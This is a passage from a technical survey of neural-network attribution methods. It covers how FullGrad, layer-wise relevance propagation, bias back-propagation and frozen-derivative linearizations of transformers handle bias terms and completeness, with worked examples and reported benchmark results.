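FullGrad(x) = ψ(gradient times input) + Σ ψ(bias contributions of one channel)

where the sum runs over all channels of all convolutional layers. The function ψ stands for post-processing. In the standard version it takes absolute values, rescales the result to improve contrast and enlarges it to the size of the input image.

Each of these operations loses part of the exact decomposition. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling, so the five contributions in the example network would add up to 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 10, although the output is 4.

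Rescaling removes the differences in size between channels, so a channel that hardly affects the output gets as much influence on the heatmap as the most important one. Suppose one channel contributes 0.001 and 0.002 at two positions, and another contributes −10 and 5. If the code takes absolute values and divides each channel by its largest value, the channels become (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5), which add up to 1.5 at both positions. The original contributions add up to about −10 and 5. Srinivas and Fleuret describe rescaling as letting each unit's map vote independently on what is important, and report that combining the maps this way gave the sharpest heatmaps.

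Enlarging a coarse grid copies or interpolates one value across many pixels, which changes the sum. It also places each contribution at the centre of the unit's patch, and a reviewer was concerned that the map ignores the rest of the patch. Fully connected layers have no spatial grid, so the map leaves out their biases. These include the output bias, which doesn't affect any gradient, so changing it doesn't change the map, even though it changes the full-gradients. On this parameter, the map therefore fails the randomization check that motivated part of the design.

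Without ψ, summing all the maps over all positions would give the exact output, as long as the sum also included the fully connected biases. Srinivas and Fleuret state that the FullGrad map is approximate. Idiap also offers two variants, one without the biases and one averaged over noisy copies of the image, and states that neither is complete.

Keeping the signs doesn't solve the problem either, as an example from the reviews of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper shows. Take y = 10 − ReLU(b − x), with b = 5 and x = 2, which gives y = 7. The input contributes 2, the bias b contributes −5, and the constant contributes 10. Raising x raises the output, but drawing the bias contribution at the position of x and adding the signed values gives 2 − 5 = −3, which suggests that x lowers it. Adding absolute values gives 7, which is no closer to the 2 that x contributes. A bias contribution belongs to a unit,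 and drawing it on a pixel suggests a connection that the decomposition doesn't contain.

### Removing pixels from photographs

Srinivas and Fleuret tested the FullGrad map by removing pixels. The usual version of this test blackens the pixels that a map ranks as most important and measures how far the network's output falls. With VGG-16 on ImageNet, they found that several methods did about as well as removing random pixels. They attribute this to the sharp edges that scattered black pixels create, which disrupt the output whether or not the pixels were important.

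They therefore removed the least important pixels instead, and measured the absolute change in the output for the highest-scoring class as a fraction of its original value. A smaller change meant the map was better at finding unimportant pixels. They tested VGG-16 with batch normalization on images from the ImageNet validation set. Removing the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output less than doing the same with the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the channels of a late convolutional layer.

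The plot on Srinivas and Fleuret's poster shows removals of 0.1% to 10% of the pixels, so it tests how well a method identifies the least important part of an image, which is usually background. It gives little evidence about how well the method ranks the rest. A reviewer also asked why removing the least important pixels wouldn't create edges too. FullGrad maps are smooth because they contain many enlarged coarse grids, so their lowest-ranked pixels are likely to lie together in patches. Removing them would create fewer edges than removing the scattered lowest-ranked pixels of a noisy gradient map. Part of FullGrad's advantage could therefore come from smoothness alone, although Grad-CAM is also smooth and did worse.

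The second test, remove and retrain, deals with artificial edges by training a new network on the altered images. Srinivas and Fleuret removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, from every image in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They then retrained a nine-layer VGG-type network. If the map ranked the informative pixels highest, the new network should be less accurate. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was lowest with FullGrad. The other methods tested included a variant of SmoothGrad that had previously done well on this test.

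Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that retraining also has a weakness, because the new network can learn from cues that the original one ignored, including the positions of the missing pixels. Low accuracy therefore indicates that the removed pixels were informative about the category, but does not show that the original network relied on them.

### Digit flipping and the choice of post-processing

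Neither test measures whether a pixel is evidence for or against a class. A reviewer was concerned that the post-processing distorts this information, and asked for a test in which it matters. One such test is digit flipping, where the aim is to turn an image of an 8 into a 3 by removing the pixels that support "8" and count against "3". The score is the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the network's probabilities for the two digits.

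Srinivas and Fleuret ran this test on MNIST, along with one that removes the least important pixels. They used two simplified FullGrad maps that enlarge the contributions without rescaling them, one taking absolute values and the other keeping the signs.

| Method | Digit flipping (higher is better) | Output change, 0.5 removed (lower is better) | Output change, 0.7 removed | Output change, 0.9 removed |
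|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Gradient | 11.92 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.44 |
| FullGrad, absolute values | 8.26 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| FullGrad, with signs | 12.93 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

Taking absolute values moved FullGrad from first place to last among the real methods on digit flipping, but improved it at every removal level in the other test. It did worse on digit flipping because a map without signs can't distinguish evidence for an 8 from evidence against it. The differences between the methods are small compared with the spread that Srinivas and Fleuret report, about 18 to 21 for each of the four, so the signed map's one-point lead over the plain gradient is weak evidence that the bias contributions helped.

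Integrated gradients did best when the least important pixels were removed. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that MNIST suits it because the pixels are either black or white and removed pixels become black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives a black pixel an attribution of exactly zero, and replacing that pixel with black doesn't change the image. Since most of a digit image is black, the method can get a perfect score at the 0.5 level without identifying anything about the digit.

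The best post-processing also varied between datasets. Enlarging absolute values without rescaling them worked much better than the standard version on MNIST, but not on ImageNet or CIFAR-100. Keeping the signs helped with digit flipping but lowered performance on the two main tests. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to choose post-processing based on the evaluation measure that matters most for their application.

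The advice is practical, but if someone picks ψ because it scores well on a measure, a good score on that measure no longer confirms that the map reflects the network. The test results are even weaker evidence for the underlying decomposition, which is the same for every ψ. A fairer comparison would fix the post-processing in advance and apply it to every method, so that the bias contributions are the only difference. The original experiments don't separate the effect of the bias contributions from that of the post-processing, and they cover only VGG-type networks, so later tests on other architectures are important for judging the FullGrad map.

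## Layer-wise relevance propagation and bias back-propagation: passing bias contributions to the inputs

The full-gradient decomposition leaves each bias contribution with its own unit, and the FullGrad map shows it at that unit's position in the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and bias back-propagation can instead pass the bias contributions back through the network until the inputs' contributions sum to the whole output. This requires a rule for dividing a bias among a unit's inputs, which the network itself doesn't determine.

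### The output as a sum over paths

A path starts at an input or a bias and follows connections to the output. If every ReLU it passes through is on, the path contributes its starting value multiplied by every weight along the way. Multiplying out the matrices in the local affine map shows that the output is the sum of these contributions. The example network has seven contributing paths at (2, 1).

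| Start of the path | Unit it passes through | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 2 | A | 2·1·2 = 4 |
| x1 = 2 | B | 2·1·(−1) = −2 |
| x2 = 1 | A | 1·1·2 = 2 |
| x2 = 1 | B | 1·(−1)·(−1) = 1 |
| A's bias, −1 | A | −1·2 = −2 |
| B's bias, 1 | B | 1·(−1) = −1 |
| Output bias, 2 | – | 2 |

The seven contributions add up to 4. Adding the contributions of paths that start at the same input gives gradient times input, (2, 3), because the derivative with respect to an input is the sum of the weight products along its paths. The paths that start at biases give the bias contributions −2, −1 and 2. Srinivas and Fleuret's identity therefore corresponds to grouping the paths by where they start. Grouping them by hidden unit instead gives 4 for A, −2 for B and 2 for the output bias.

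There are too many paths to list in practice. A network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 64 units has about 206 million paths from its inputs. Backpropagation computes the grouped sums without visiting each path.

Any grouping that uses each path once has the right total, so the grouping can also be learned. Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, learn one separately for each image. They give every filter a number between 0 and 1 that assigns it to a positive or a negative group. Paths that stay within one group form that group's part of the output, and paths that mix the two form a remainder. They adjust the numbers to make the positive part large, the negative part low and the remainder small. In the example network, the method would put A in the positive group, with input contributions (4, 2), and B in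 the negative group, with (−2, 1).

The three parts add up to the output, but the final heatmap leaves out the remainder, so it may not be complete. The split depends on the optimisation target as well as the network.

Bias paths contain no input, so grouping paths by input can't assign any of them to an input. Attributing the whole output to the inputs therefore requires a separate convention for assigning bias paths.

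### Relevance and its conservation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy. The output unit starts with relevance equal to f(x). Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, layer by layer, until the relevance reaches the inputs. Conservation requires the total to stay the same in every layer:

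f(x) = … = sum of relevance in layer 2 = sum of relevance in layer 1

If this holds all the way down, the inputs' relevance is complete with respect to the output.

Bach and colleagues point out that an attribution can satisfy conservation without being meaningful. Their counterexample for a linear model divides the output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each input's term. For the local affine map x1 + 3·x2 − 1 at (2, 1), this gives (1.6, 2.4), which sums to the output of 4. But every input gets the same sign as the output, so no input can count as evidence against the prediction.

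Their basic rule for networks divides relevance in proportion to signed contributions. Let ai be the output of unit i, wij its weight on unit j, and zj the pre-activation of unit j, including its bias. Unit j sends unit i the relevance

(ai·wij / zj) · Rj

where Rj is the relevance that unit j holds. The numerators add up to zj minus the bias, so the bias keeps the fraction bj/zj. Conservation over the inputs is therefore only approximate, as Bach and colleagues state.

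In the example network, the output unit has relevance 4 and pre-activation 4, to which A contributes 4, B contributes −2 and the bias contributes 2. A therefore receives relevance 4 and B receives −2. A's pre-activation of 2 consists of 2 from x1, 1 from x2 and −1 from the bias, so A sends 4 to x1 and 2 to x2, and its bias keeps −2. B sends −2 to x1 and 1 to x2, and its bias keeps −1. In total, the inputs receive (2, 3), which equals gradient times input, and the relevance each bias keeps equals its bias contribution.

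### Why the basic rule reproduces gradient times input

The match holds for every ReLU network. Suppose the relevance of each unit in some layer equals its output times the derivative of f with respect to that output. This is true at the top, where the relevance is f(x) and the derivative is 1. The output of an active unit equals its pre-activation, so dividing its relevance by its pre-activation leaves the derivative. The unit then passes ai·wij times that derivative to unit i. Inactive units have zero relevance and pass nothing. By the chain rule, the total that unit i receives is ai times the derivative of f with respect to ai. The same statement therefore holds one layer down, and eventually at the inputs.

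Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for any activation function, the basic rule equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of a unit's output to its pre-activation replaces the slope. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 or 0, the same as the slope. For tanh, it is the average slope between zero and the pre-activation. They credit earlier proofs of the ReLU case to Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) and Kindermans and colleagues (2016). The denominator in their printed formula for the rule adds the bias once for every input, but the proof needs it only once.

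The sigmoid function outputs 0.5 at zero, so the ratio grows without limit as the pre-activation approaches zero. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments, the rule then concentrated the attributions on a few features and failed to produce meaningful maps.

Bach and colleagues also add a small stabiliser ε to the magnitude of each denominator to keep it away from zero. The stabiliser absorbs relevance too, so with ε = 1 the example's (2, 3) shrinks to about (1.07, 1.6). For a ReLU network, the basic rule hardly needs the stabiliser, because a unit's relevance approaches zero together with its pre-activation.

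### Two complete attributions that disagree

Because the basic rule assigns −1 to the biases, its input attributions sum to 5 rather than 4. Bach and colleagues describe two ways to pass all the relevance to the inputs. One redistributes each bias over the unit's inputs. The simplest version splits the bias equally, adding the same share to every input's contribution. The other omits biases from the denominators, so the inputs' fractions add up to 1.

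| Step at (2, 1) | Basic rule | Equal splitting | Omitting biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of A | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Relevance of B | −2 | −1 | −4 |
| From A to x1 and x2 | 4 and 2 | 3.75 and 1.25 | 16/3 and 8/3 |
| From B to x1 and x2 | −2 and 1 | −1.25 and 0.25 | −8 and 4 |
| Attribution to x1 | 2 | 2.5 | −8/3 |
| Attribution to x2 | 3 | 1.5 | 20/3 |
| Sum | 5 | 4 | 4 |

With equal splitting, A and B each receive half of the output bias of 2, which raises their relevance to 5 and −1. At A, the bias of −1 takes 0.5 from each input's contribution, leaving 1.5 and 0.5, so x1 receives three quarters of A's relevance. Omitting the biases makes the fractions at B more extreme. The contributions of x1 and x2 there are 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so x1 receives 200% of B's relevance of −4 and x2 receives −100%.

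Equal splitting ranks x1 first, while omitting biases gives x1 a negative attribution. Both attributions are complete with respect to the output, so completeness can't settle the disagreement, but it can be tested by removing each input. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 2, from 4 to 2, and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 3, from 4 to 1. By this test, omitting biases gives x1 the wrong sign, and equal splitting puts the inputs in the wrong order. The basic rule matches both effects, although it is the only one of the three that is incomplete. This match is specific to the example, where neither removal moves the input outside its linear region, boundary included.

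Another approach is to remove the biases and change the weights to compensate. *VisualBackProp* (2016), a method for highlighting the parts of an image that a convolutional network uses, defines contributions by replacing the network with a bias-free one. It rescales the weights using the activities recorded for the image.

### Denominators near zero

Omitting biases makes the rule unstable when a unit is on mainly because of its bias. The inputs' contributions to B add up to x1 − x2, which is zero when the two inputs are equal. B's pre-activation is then 1, all of it from the bias, and the rule divides B's relevance by zero.

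Close to that line the attributions become very large. At (2, 1.9) the network outputs 6.7 and the rule gives about (−27.1, 33.8). At (2, 2.1) the output is 7.3 and the rule gives about (29.0, −21.7). Both attributions change sign, although the two points lie in the same linear region and gradient times input only moves from (2, 5.7) to (2, 6.3). The rule's attributions still add up to the output exactly at both points. Bach and colleagues note that the formula needs adapting for zero denominators. A stabiliser would limit the values, but it would also absorb relevance and break completeness.

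Equal splitting has a similar weakness elsewhere. The output bias gives A a relevance of 1 even when A contributes almost nothing, and the rule then divides A's relevance by its small pre-activation. At (1, 0.1), where A's pre-activation is 0.1, the input relevances are about (5.29, −4.99), although the output is only 0.3.

The αβ rule avoids such cancellation by handling positive and negative contributions separately. It divides each contribution by the total of its own sign, including the bias if it has that sign. It then multiplies the positive fractions by α and subtracts β times the negative ones, where α − β = 1. No fraction can exceed 1, because all the terms in a denominator have the same sign. But the biases still absorb relevance, and the user has to choose α. At (2, 1), the decomposition is incomplete both for α = 1, which gives about (1.78, 0.89) with a sum of 2.67, and for α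 = 2, which gives about (1.78, 7.56) with a sum of 9.33.

### Bias back-propagation

Bias back-propagation leaves gradient times input alone and distributes only the total offset. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, compute it in one pass from the output to the inputs:

1. Start at the output unit with its bias.
2. Divide this amount among the units that feed the output, using shares that sum to 1.
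3. Add each unit's own bias contribution to the amount it has received.
4. Divide the new amounts among the units one layer down, and repeat until the inputs hold everything.

Because the shares always sum to 1, the inputs' amounts add up to the total offset c. Adding gradient times input to each amount gives an attribution that sums to f(x).

With equal shares in the example network, the output bias of 2 gives 1 each to A and B. Their own bias contributions are −2 and −1, so the totals are −1 for A and 0 for B. Dividing these equally between the inputs gives (−0.5, −0.5), and adding (2, 3) gives (1.5, 2.5). This ranks x2 first, whereas LRP with equal splitting gives (2.5, 1.5) and ranks x1 first. Both methods divide every bias equally, but LRP then merges the bias share with the rest of a unit's relevance and passes on the total in proportion to the contributions, while bias back-propagation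 keeps the bias amounts separate.

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes propose three weighting rules. Their first treats a bias as compensation. If a unit's bias is negative, they reason, its positive contributions were larger than needed, so the inputs with the largest positive contributions should take most of the bias. If the bias is positive, the most negative contributions should take most of it. The share for each input is proportional to

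exp(−sign(b)·contribution / T)

where T is a temperature that controls how concentrated the shares are. Inputs whose contribution is exactly zero receive no share, so no bias passes to a unit that is off. The other two rules base the shares on the inputs' contributions to the gradient part instead of on compensation.

At T = 1, which the experiments used, the first rule gives B almost all of the output bias, because B's contribution is negative. It then gives x1 73% of A's amount and x2 95% of B's. The bias part is about (−1.41, 0.41), and the full attribution is (0.59, 3.41). The attribution approaches (0, 4) as T approaches zero and the equal-share result of (1.5, 2.5) as T grows, and all three attributions are complete.

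The idea of compensation is also open to question, because a bias has the same value for every image and so can't be a response to the contributions on one particular image. The rule also violates implementation invariance, because the exponential makes the shares depend on the scale of a hidden unit. Doubling A's incoming weights and bias while halving its output weight doesn't change the function, but it changes the attribution at T = 1 from (0.59, 3.41) to (0.29, 3.71).

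### How much the offset matters to accuracy

Deep networks may have a large offset. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that fewer ReLUs tend to be on in deep layers, which shrinks the gradient, so the biases account for more of the output.

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes measured the importance of the offset c by splitting each class's score into w·x and c, then classifying test images with only one part. The table gives test accuracy in percent. Its last three columns use the same trained network.

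| Dataset | Trained without biases | Trained with biases | Using w·x only | Using c only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.0 | 90.9 | 71.5 | 62.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.8 | 66.8 | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.1 | 94.7 | 76.1 | 24.6 |

Guessing would score about 10% on the two datasets with ten classes and 1% on CIFAR-100, so the offset alone contains much information about the class. This is possible because the offset changes with the activation pattern, which depends on the image. Ignoring the offset lowers a trained network's accuracy by 18.6 to 26.5 percentage points, which is a strong argument against attributions that drop it without comment.

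Networks trained without biases lose only 0.6 to 4.0 points, so the tasks themselves hardly require biases. A network trained with biases still comes to rely on them, so an explanation of that network has to account for them. The experiment doesn't show which pixels should receive the offset, because it uses c as a single number per class.

### Image results for bias back-propagation

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes compared the 10% of pixels with the strongest bias attribution to the 10% with the strongest gradient attribution on two sets of photographs. Depending on the weighting rule, 55% to 59% of the bias pixels were not among the gradient pixels on ImageNet, and 44% to 51% were not on STL-10. They conclude that the bias attributions complement the gradient. In a picture of a fireguard, for example, the gradient showed only the guard's shape, while the bias attribution also highlighted the fire.

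The overlap figures give limited support to that conclusion. Two unrelated selections of 10% of the pixels would differ in about 90% of their pixels, so the bias and gradient maps overlap far more than they would by chance. The pixels that differ could mark useful evidence or noise, and counting them isn't enough to tell which.

They also examined where the patterns come from by leaving out the biases of some layers of a VGG-11 image classifier. Biases in early layers added noise to the maps, and those in later layers tended to highlight larger parts, such as the heads of a dog and a bird. On the MNIST digit-flipping test, they report results comparable to integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. This suggests that the attributions distinguish between classes, but not that they do so better than methods that don't treat biases separately.

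### Keeping the biases separate in sensor fusion

Later work on cars with several sensors measures the effect of giving inputs shares of a constant. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, split a network's output into one part per sensor and a bias part. They run the network once on all the sensor data and record each activation's ratio of output to input. They then fix these ratios and run the network three more times, with only the camera data, only the radar data, and neither, assigning the constants to the bias part. By linearity, the three parts add up to the original output. If x1 were the camera and x2 the radar, the example's output of 4 would split into 2 for the camera, 3 for the radar and −1 for the bias.

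The method can also give each part an equal share of the batch-normalization constants. Park and colleagues compared the options by replacing one sensor's data with data from an unrelated scene and correlating that sensor's part of the prediction before and after the replacement. A low correlation means that the part depends on its own sensor's data. In a vehicle-detection network with camera and radar, the radar part's correlation was 0.50 with equal shares and 0.15 with the constants kept separate. The camera part's correlation barely differed, at 0.42 and 0.38.

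With laser ranging in place of radar, keeping the constants separate lowered the laser part's correlation from 0.41 to 0.08 but raised the camera part's from 0.48 to 0.60. The evidence for separating the constants is therefore strong for radar and laser data but mixed for camera data. The radar result occurs because a constant added to the radar part stays the same whatever the radar detects.

In the same test, the part belonging to the unchanged sensor had a correlation of essentially 1.00. This is weak evidence about the network's real behaviour, because the method keeps the ratios from the original scene. In a real run, new radar data could switch units on or off and so change how the network uses the camera image.

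Park and colleagues also found that the bias part alone could locate some vehicles, much as the offset alone could classify images. They tried using Shapley values to pass this part back to the sensors. When they replaced the radar data, the camera part's correlation was 0.94 with this method, compared with 0.69 for Shapley values computed on the whole prediction and 1.00 when they kept the bias part separate.

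### Backward propagation as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) assigns weights to backward paths through the network, building on a 2025 proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that a ReLU network's output equals the value of a two-player game. Play starts at the output and moves back one layer at a time. At each unit, the player whose turn it is decides whether to stop or continue, and the turn passes to the opponent when play crosses a negative weight. The players' best strategies determine how much weight each path carries.

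The paper's first theorem recovers the gradient by adding, for each input, the weights of the paths that arrive on the first player's turn and subtracting the weights of those that arrive on the opponent's. In the example network, x1 has a path of weight 2 through A that arrives on the first player's turn and a path of weight 1 through B that arrives on the opponent's, so its derivative is 2 − 1 = 1. Both paths from x2 arrive on the first player's turn, since the one through B crosses two negative weights, so the derivative for x2 is 2 + 1 = 3. A heatmap of the gradient would show only the net value of 1 for x1, while the 2 and the 1 remain separate in the game.

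A second theorem recovers the αβ rule for ReLU networks from a variant in which the players choose their routes at random, with probabilities that depend on the contributions. A path can end at a bias, which corresponds to the bias absorbing relevance. The stabiliser ε adds another way for a path to end. The theorem accounts for the missing relevance but does not assign it to the inputs, so the attributions remain incomplete whenever the biases absorb a nonzero total.

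Comparing the distributions of paths can also reveal differences that heatmaps miss, because two networks can give similar attributions through different paths. The paper computes the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, in a single backward pass. When the experimenters replaced a network's trained layers with random ones step by step, this distance separated the trained network from the randomized ones even where their heatmaps remained similar.

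## Transformers: exact sums after freezing the nonlinear parts

Language models are not piecewise linear, so exact decompositions of them require holding parts of the computation fixed, as Park and colleagues did with activation ratios.

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers, its embedding. Every layer then adds to the residual stream, a running vector at each token's position. An attention block moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. The model uses the vector at the last position to compute one logit for every possible next token.

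Four operations prevent a transformer from having a local affine map. Its activation functions are smooth, its normalization layers divide each vector by its own size, its attention weights depend on the input, and its MLPs often multiply two functions of the input.

### Two ways to linearize one activation

A common smooth activation is SiLU, also called Swish, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid:

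SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

At z = 1 the output is 0.731. One line through this point is the tangent, with slope 0.928, which needs an offset of −0.197 to reach the right value. Another is the line from the origin, whose slope is the ratio of output to input, 0.731, and which needs no offset:

0.928·1 − 0.197 = 0.731

0.731·1 + 0 = 0.731

Both sums are exact, but only the tangent's slope is the true derivative. For SiLU, the ratio is σ(z), and the tangent's offset is −z²·σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)).

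| z | SiLU(z) | Slope of the tangent | Offset of the tangent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.238 | −0.091 | −0.420 | 0.119 |
| −1 | −0.269 | 0.072 | −0.197 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.928 | −0.197 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 3.928 | 1.053 | −0.283 | 0.982 |

The tangent slope approximates the effect of a small change in z, while the ratio gives the exact effect of setting z to zero. Raising z from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by 0.094, compared with estimates of 0.093 from the tangent slope and 0.073 from the ratio. Reducing z from 1 to zero lowers the output by 0.731, which equals the ratio times z, whereas the tangent slope times z is 0.928. At z = −2, the two slopes have opposite signs.

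For a ReLU the two slopes coincide away from zero, so the distinction didn't arise for piecewise-linear networks. The ratio is the modified gradient that Ancona and colleagues found in the basic LRP rule. This ratio causes no trouble for SiLU or the similar GELU, because both functions pass through the origin and their ratios stay between 0 and 1.

Replacing the ReLUs of the example network with SiLUs lowers its output at (2, 1) from 4 to 3.76.

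| Part of the output | Tangent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| x2 | 3.27 | 2.64 |
| The three biases together | −1.27 | −0.64 |
| Offsets of the activations | −0.42 | 0 |
| Sum | 3.76 | 3.76 |

The ratio removes the activation offsets but leaves the bias contributions. Leaving them in matters less for language models than for image classifiers, because many open-weight language models have no biases in their weighted sums (Golden, 2025, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*).

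### Freezing normalization and attention

RMSNorm, a common normalization layer in language models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For the vector (3, 4), this divisor is 3.54 and the output is (0.85, 1.13). Freezing the divisor means treating 3.54 as a constant, so the first output, 0.85, is due entirely to the first entry.

With the true derivative, gradient times input for that first output is (0.54, −0.54), which adds up to zero. The same happens for every vector. Scaling a vector by a positive number doesn't change its normalized version, so the layer is homogeneous of degree 0, and the total is zero by Euler's theorem. If the vector entering a model's last normalization layer were multiplied by the true gradient of a logit, the products would therefore add up to almost zero, however large the logit. The total wouldn't be exactly zero, because the layer adds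 a small constant to its divisor. Freezing the divisor makes the products add up to the output again, but it hides a real effect. Raising the second entry from 4 lowers the first output, yet the second entry's attribution is zero.

Attention needs similar treatment. An attention head scores the current position against itself and each earlier position, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up vectors from those positions, each multiplied by its weight. With the weights frozen, this is an ordinary weighted sum. For example, if two positions have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 5 and −2, they contribute 4.5 and −0.2 to an output of 4.3. The ratio wouldn't work on the softmax itself, because n scores of zero produce weights of 1/n, and no slope times zero gives 1/n.

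In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine these rules, which build on work that adapted LRP to transformers. They freeze the RMSNorm divisor, the SiLU sigmoid and the attention weights, and call the result a replacement model. It has the same forward pass as the original and differs only in its derivatives.

### Why a product counts twice

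A gated MLP computes two weighted sums of its input, applies SiLU to one of them (the gate) and multiplies the result by the other. SiLU(x) is x times sigmoid(x), so freezing the sigmoid leaves a product of two weighted sums, which still isn't linear in the input.

Gradient times input counts a product g·u twice, because the product's derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor. As in the earlier case of x1·x2, dividing by 2 gives the correct sum.

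The unit SiLU(x1)·x2 shows the options. At (1, 2) it outputs 1.46.

| Treatment | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 1.86 | 1.46 | 3.32 |
| Frozen sigmoid | 1.46 | 1.46 | 2.92 |
| Frozen sigmoid, then halving | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| Whole factor SiLU(x1) frozen | 0 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

The last two rows are both complete with respect to the output, but they give entirely different values for x1. Setting either input to zero would remove the whole output, which favours dividing it equally, and the Shapley value with a zero baseline also gives 0.73 to each. But equal division is still a convention, like the rules for dividing up a bias.

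The halving has to happen at every product rather than once at the end. Arora and colleagues note that without halving, attribution doubles each time a path passes through a gated MLP. A path through ten of them would count 1,024 times and a path that bypasses them all would count once, so no single correction to the total could fix the individual attributions.

### One matrix for each token

Golden applies the freezing to whole models, choosing the last row of the table for gated MLPs. Software computes the derivative of the model's output vector with respect to every token's embedding, while treating as constants the divisors in normalization, the attention weights and the entire SiLU factor of each gated MLP. This gives one matrix per token, and

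y = J0·x0 + J1·x1 + … + Jk·xk

where x0 to xk are the embeddings and y is the vector from which the model computes its logits. In Llama 3.2 3B an embedding has 3,072 entries, so each matrix has about 9.4 million.

Golden tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 families. The largest was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The relative error is the standard deviation of the difference between the reconstructed and actual output vectors, divided by that of the actual vector. It was about 10^−6 with 32-bit numbers and 10^−3 with 16-bit. The final version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports errors below 10^−13 at double precision. The ordinary Jacobian, which contains the true derivatives, does not reproduce the output.

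The error should shrink as numerical precision increases, and seeing it do so confirms that the code freezes the right parts. It doesn't show that the matrices describe the computation well. For a single token with embedding x and output y, the matrix y·xᵀ/|x|² also maps x to y exactly, and anyone could write it down without looking inside the model. Anything the matrices explain must therefore come from their structure, since exactness alone is not enough.

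To study that structure, Golden uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of terms that each map one input direction to one output direction. A few terms dominated. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the output directions of the strongest terms corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway", "Golden" and "most", though in the early layers the words were unintelligible. These findings suggest that the matrices contain something meaningful. But a term's strength comes from the matrix alone, so it doesn't fully determine how much the term adds to this particular output, which also depends on how well the embedding lines up with the term's input direction.

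In a pilot experiment, Golden took a model's matrix for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer and mixed its output into the same model's activity on another prompt. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Gemma 3 12B, asked about a visit to New York, wrote about a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". The paper shows three examples, too few to judge how reliable the technique is.

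The sum accounts for the whole output at one prompt, but unlike a local affine map, it doesn't hold for any other input. Golden warns that the matrices can be extremely different even for nearby inputs. He considers this less important for language models, because real inputs are sequences of tokens and never fall between embeddings. That is a fair reply to concerns about tiny perturbations, but it doesn't help predict the effect of replacing a word in the prompt, since changing one token changes the matrices of all the others.

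### Finding circuits with relevance patching

Arora and colleagues use the frozen and halved derivatives in relevance patching (RelP) to look for circuits, small groups of units that account for a particular behaviour. Jafari and colleagues developed the same method at the same time. The simplest form multiplies each unit's activation by the derivative of the output in the replacement model. A second form subtracts the unit's activation on a contrasting prompt before multiplying.

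Arora and colleagues prove completeness for the first form. At any depth, the scores of all residual stream entries add up to the output. The scores of one layer's MLP neurons add up only to the part of the output that passes through that layer. Scores from different layers overlap because one path can run through neurons in several layers. The proof doesn't extend to the second form, which takes its derivatives from the original prompt alone, so its scores generally don't add up to the difference between the two outputs.

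The main experiment uses subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". The contrasting prompt uses the singular "secretary". For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues ranked units on 300 pairs of prompts. They then tested circuits on 40 other pairs by keeping the top-ranked units and setting all other units of the same kind to their average activation.

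They then measured how much of the difference between the two verbs' logits remained. Ideally, all of it remains when only the circuit is active, and none remains when only the circuit is disabled. They call the second measure "completeness", a different use of the word from the one for attributions that sum to the output.

With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons came close to the ideal on both measures. Integrated gradients did worse in almost every setting, although it used ten gradient evaluations and RelP used one. The result held when the ranking used no contrasting prompts. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the MLPs' output coordinates. With RelP, neurons did as well as features from sparse autoencoders, which need extra training and reconstruct the model's activity only approximately.

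This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of completeness, because RelP differs from integrated gradients in its freezing, halving and use of a single point instead of a path. Ten samples are also few for integrated gradients, since Sotoudeh and Thakur's much smaller image networks needed far more.

A second test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, suggests that the advantage depends on the size of the units. It ranks the connections between whole attention heads and MLPs. A score of 0 means that circuits of every size behave like the full model.

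| Method on Llama 3.1 | Two simplest tasks | Multiple choice | Science questions, easy | Science questions, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
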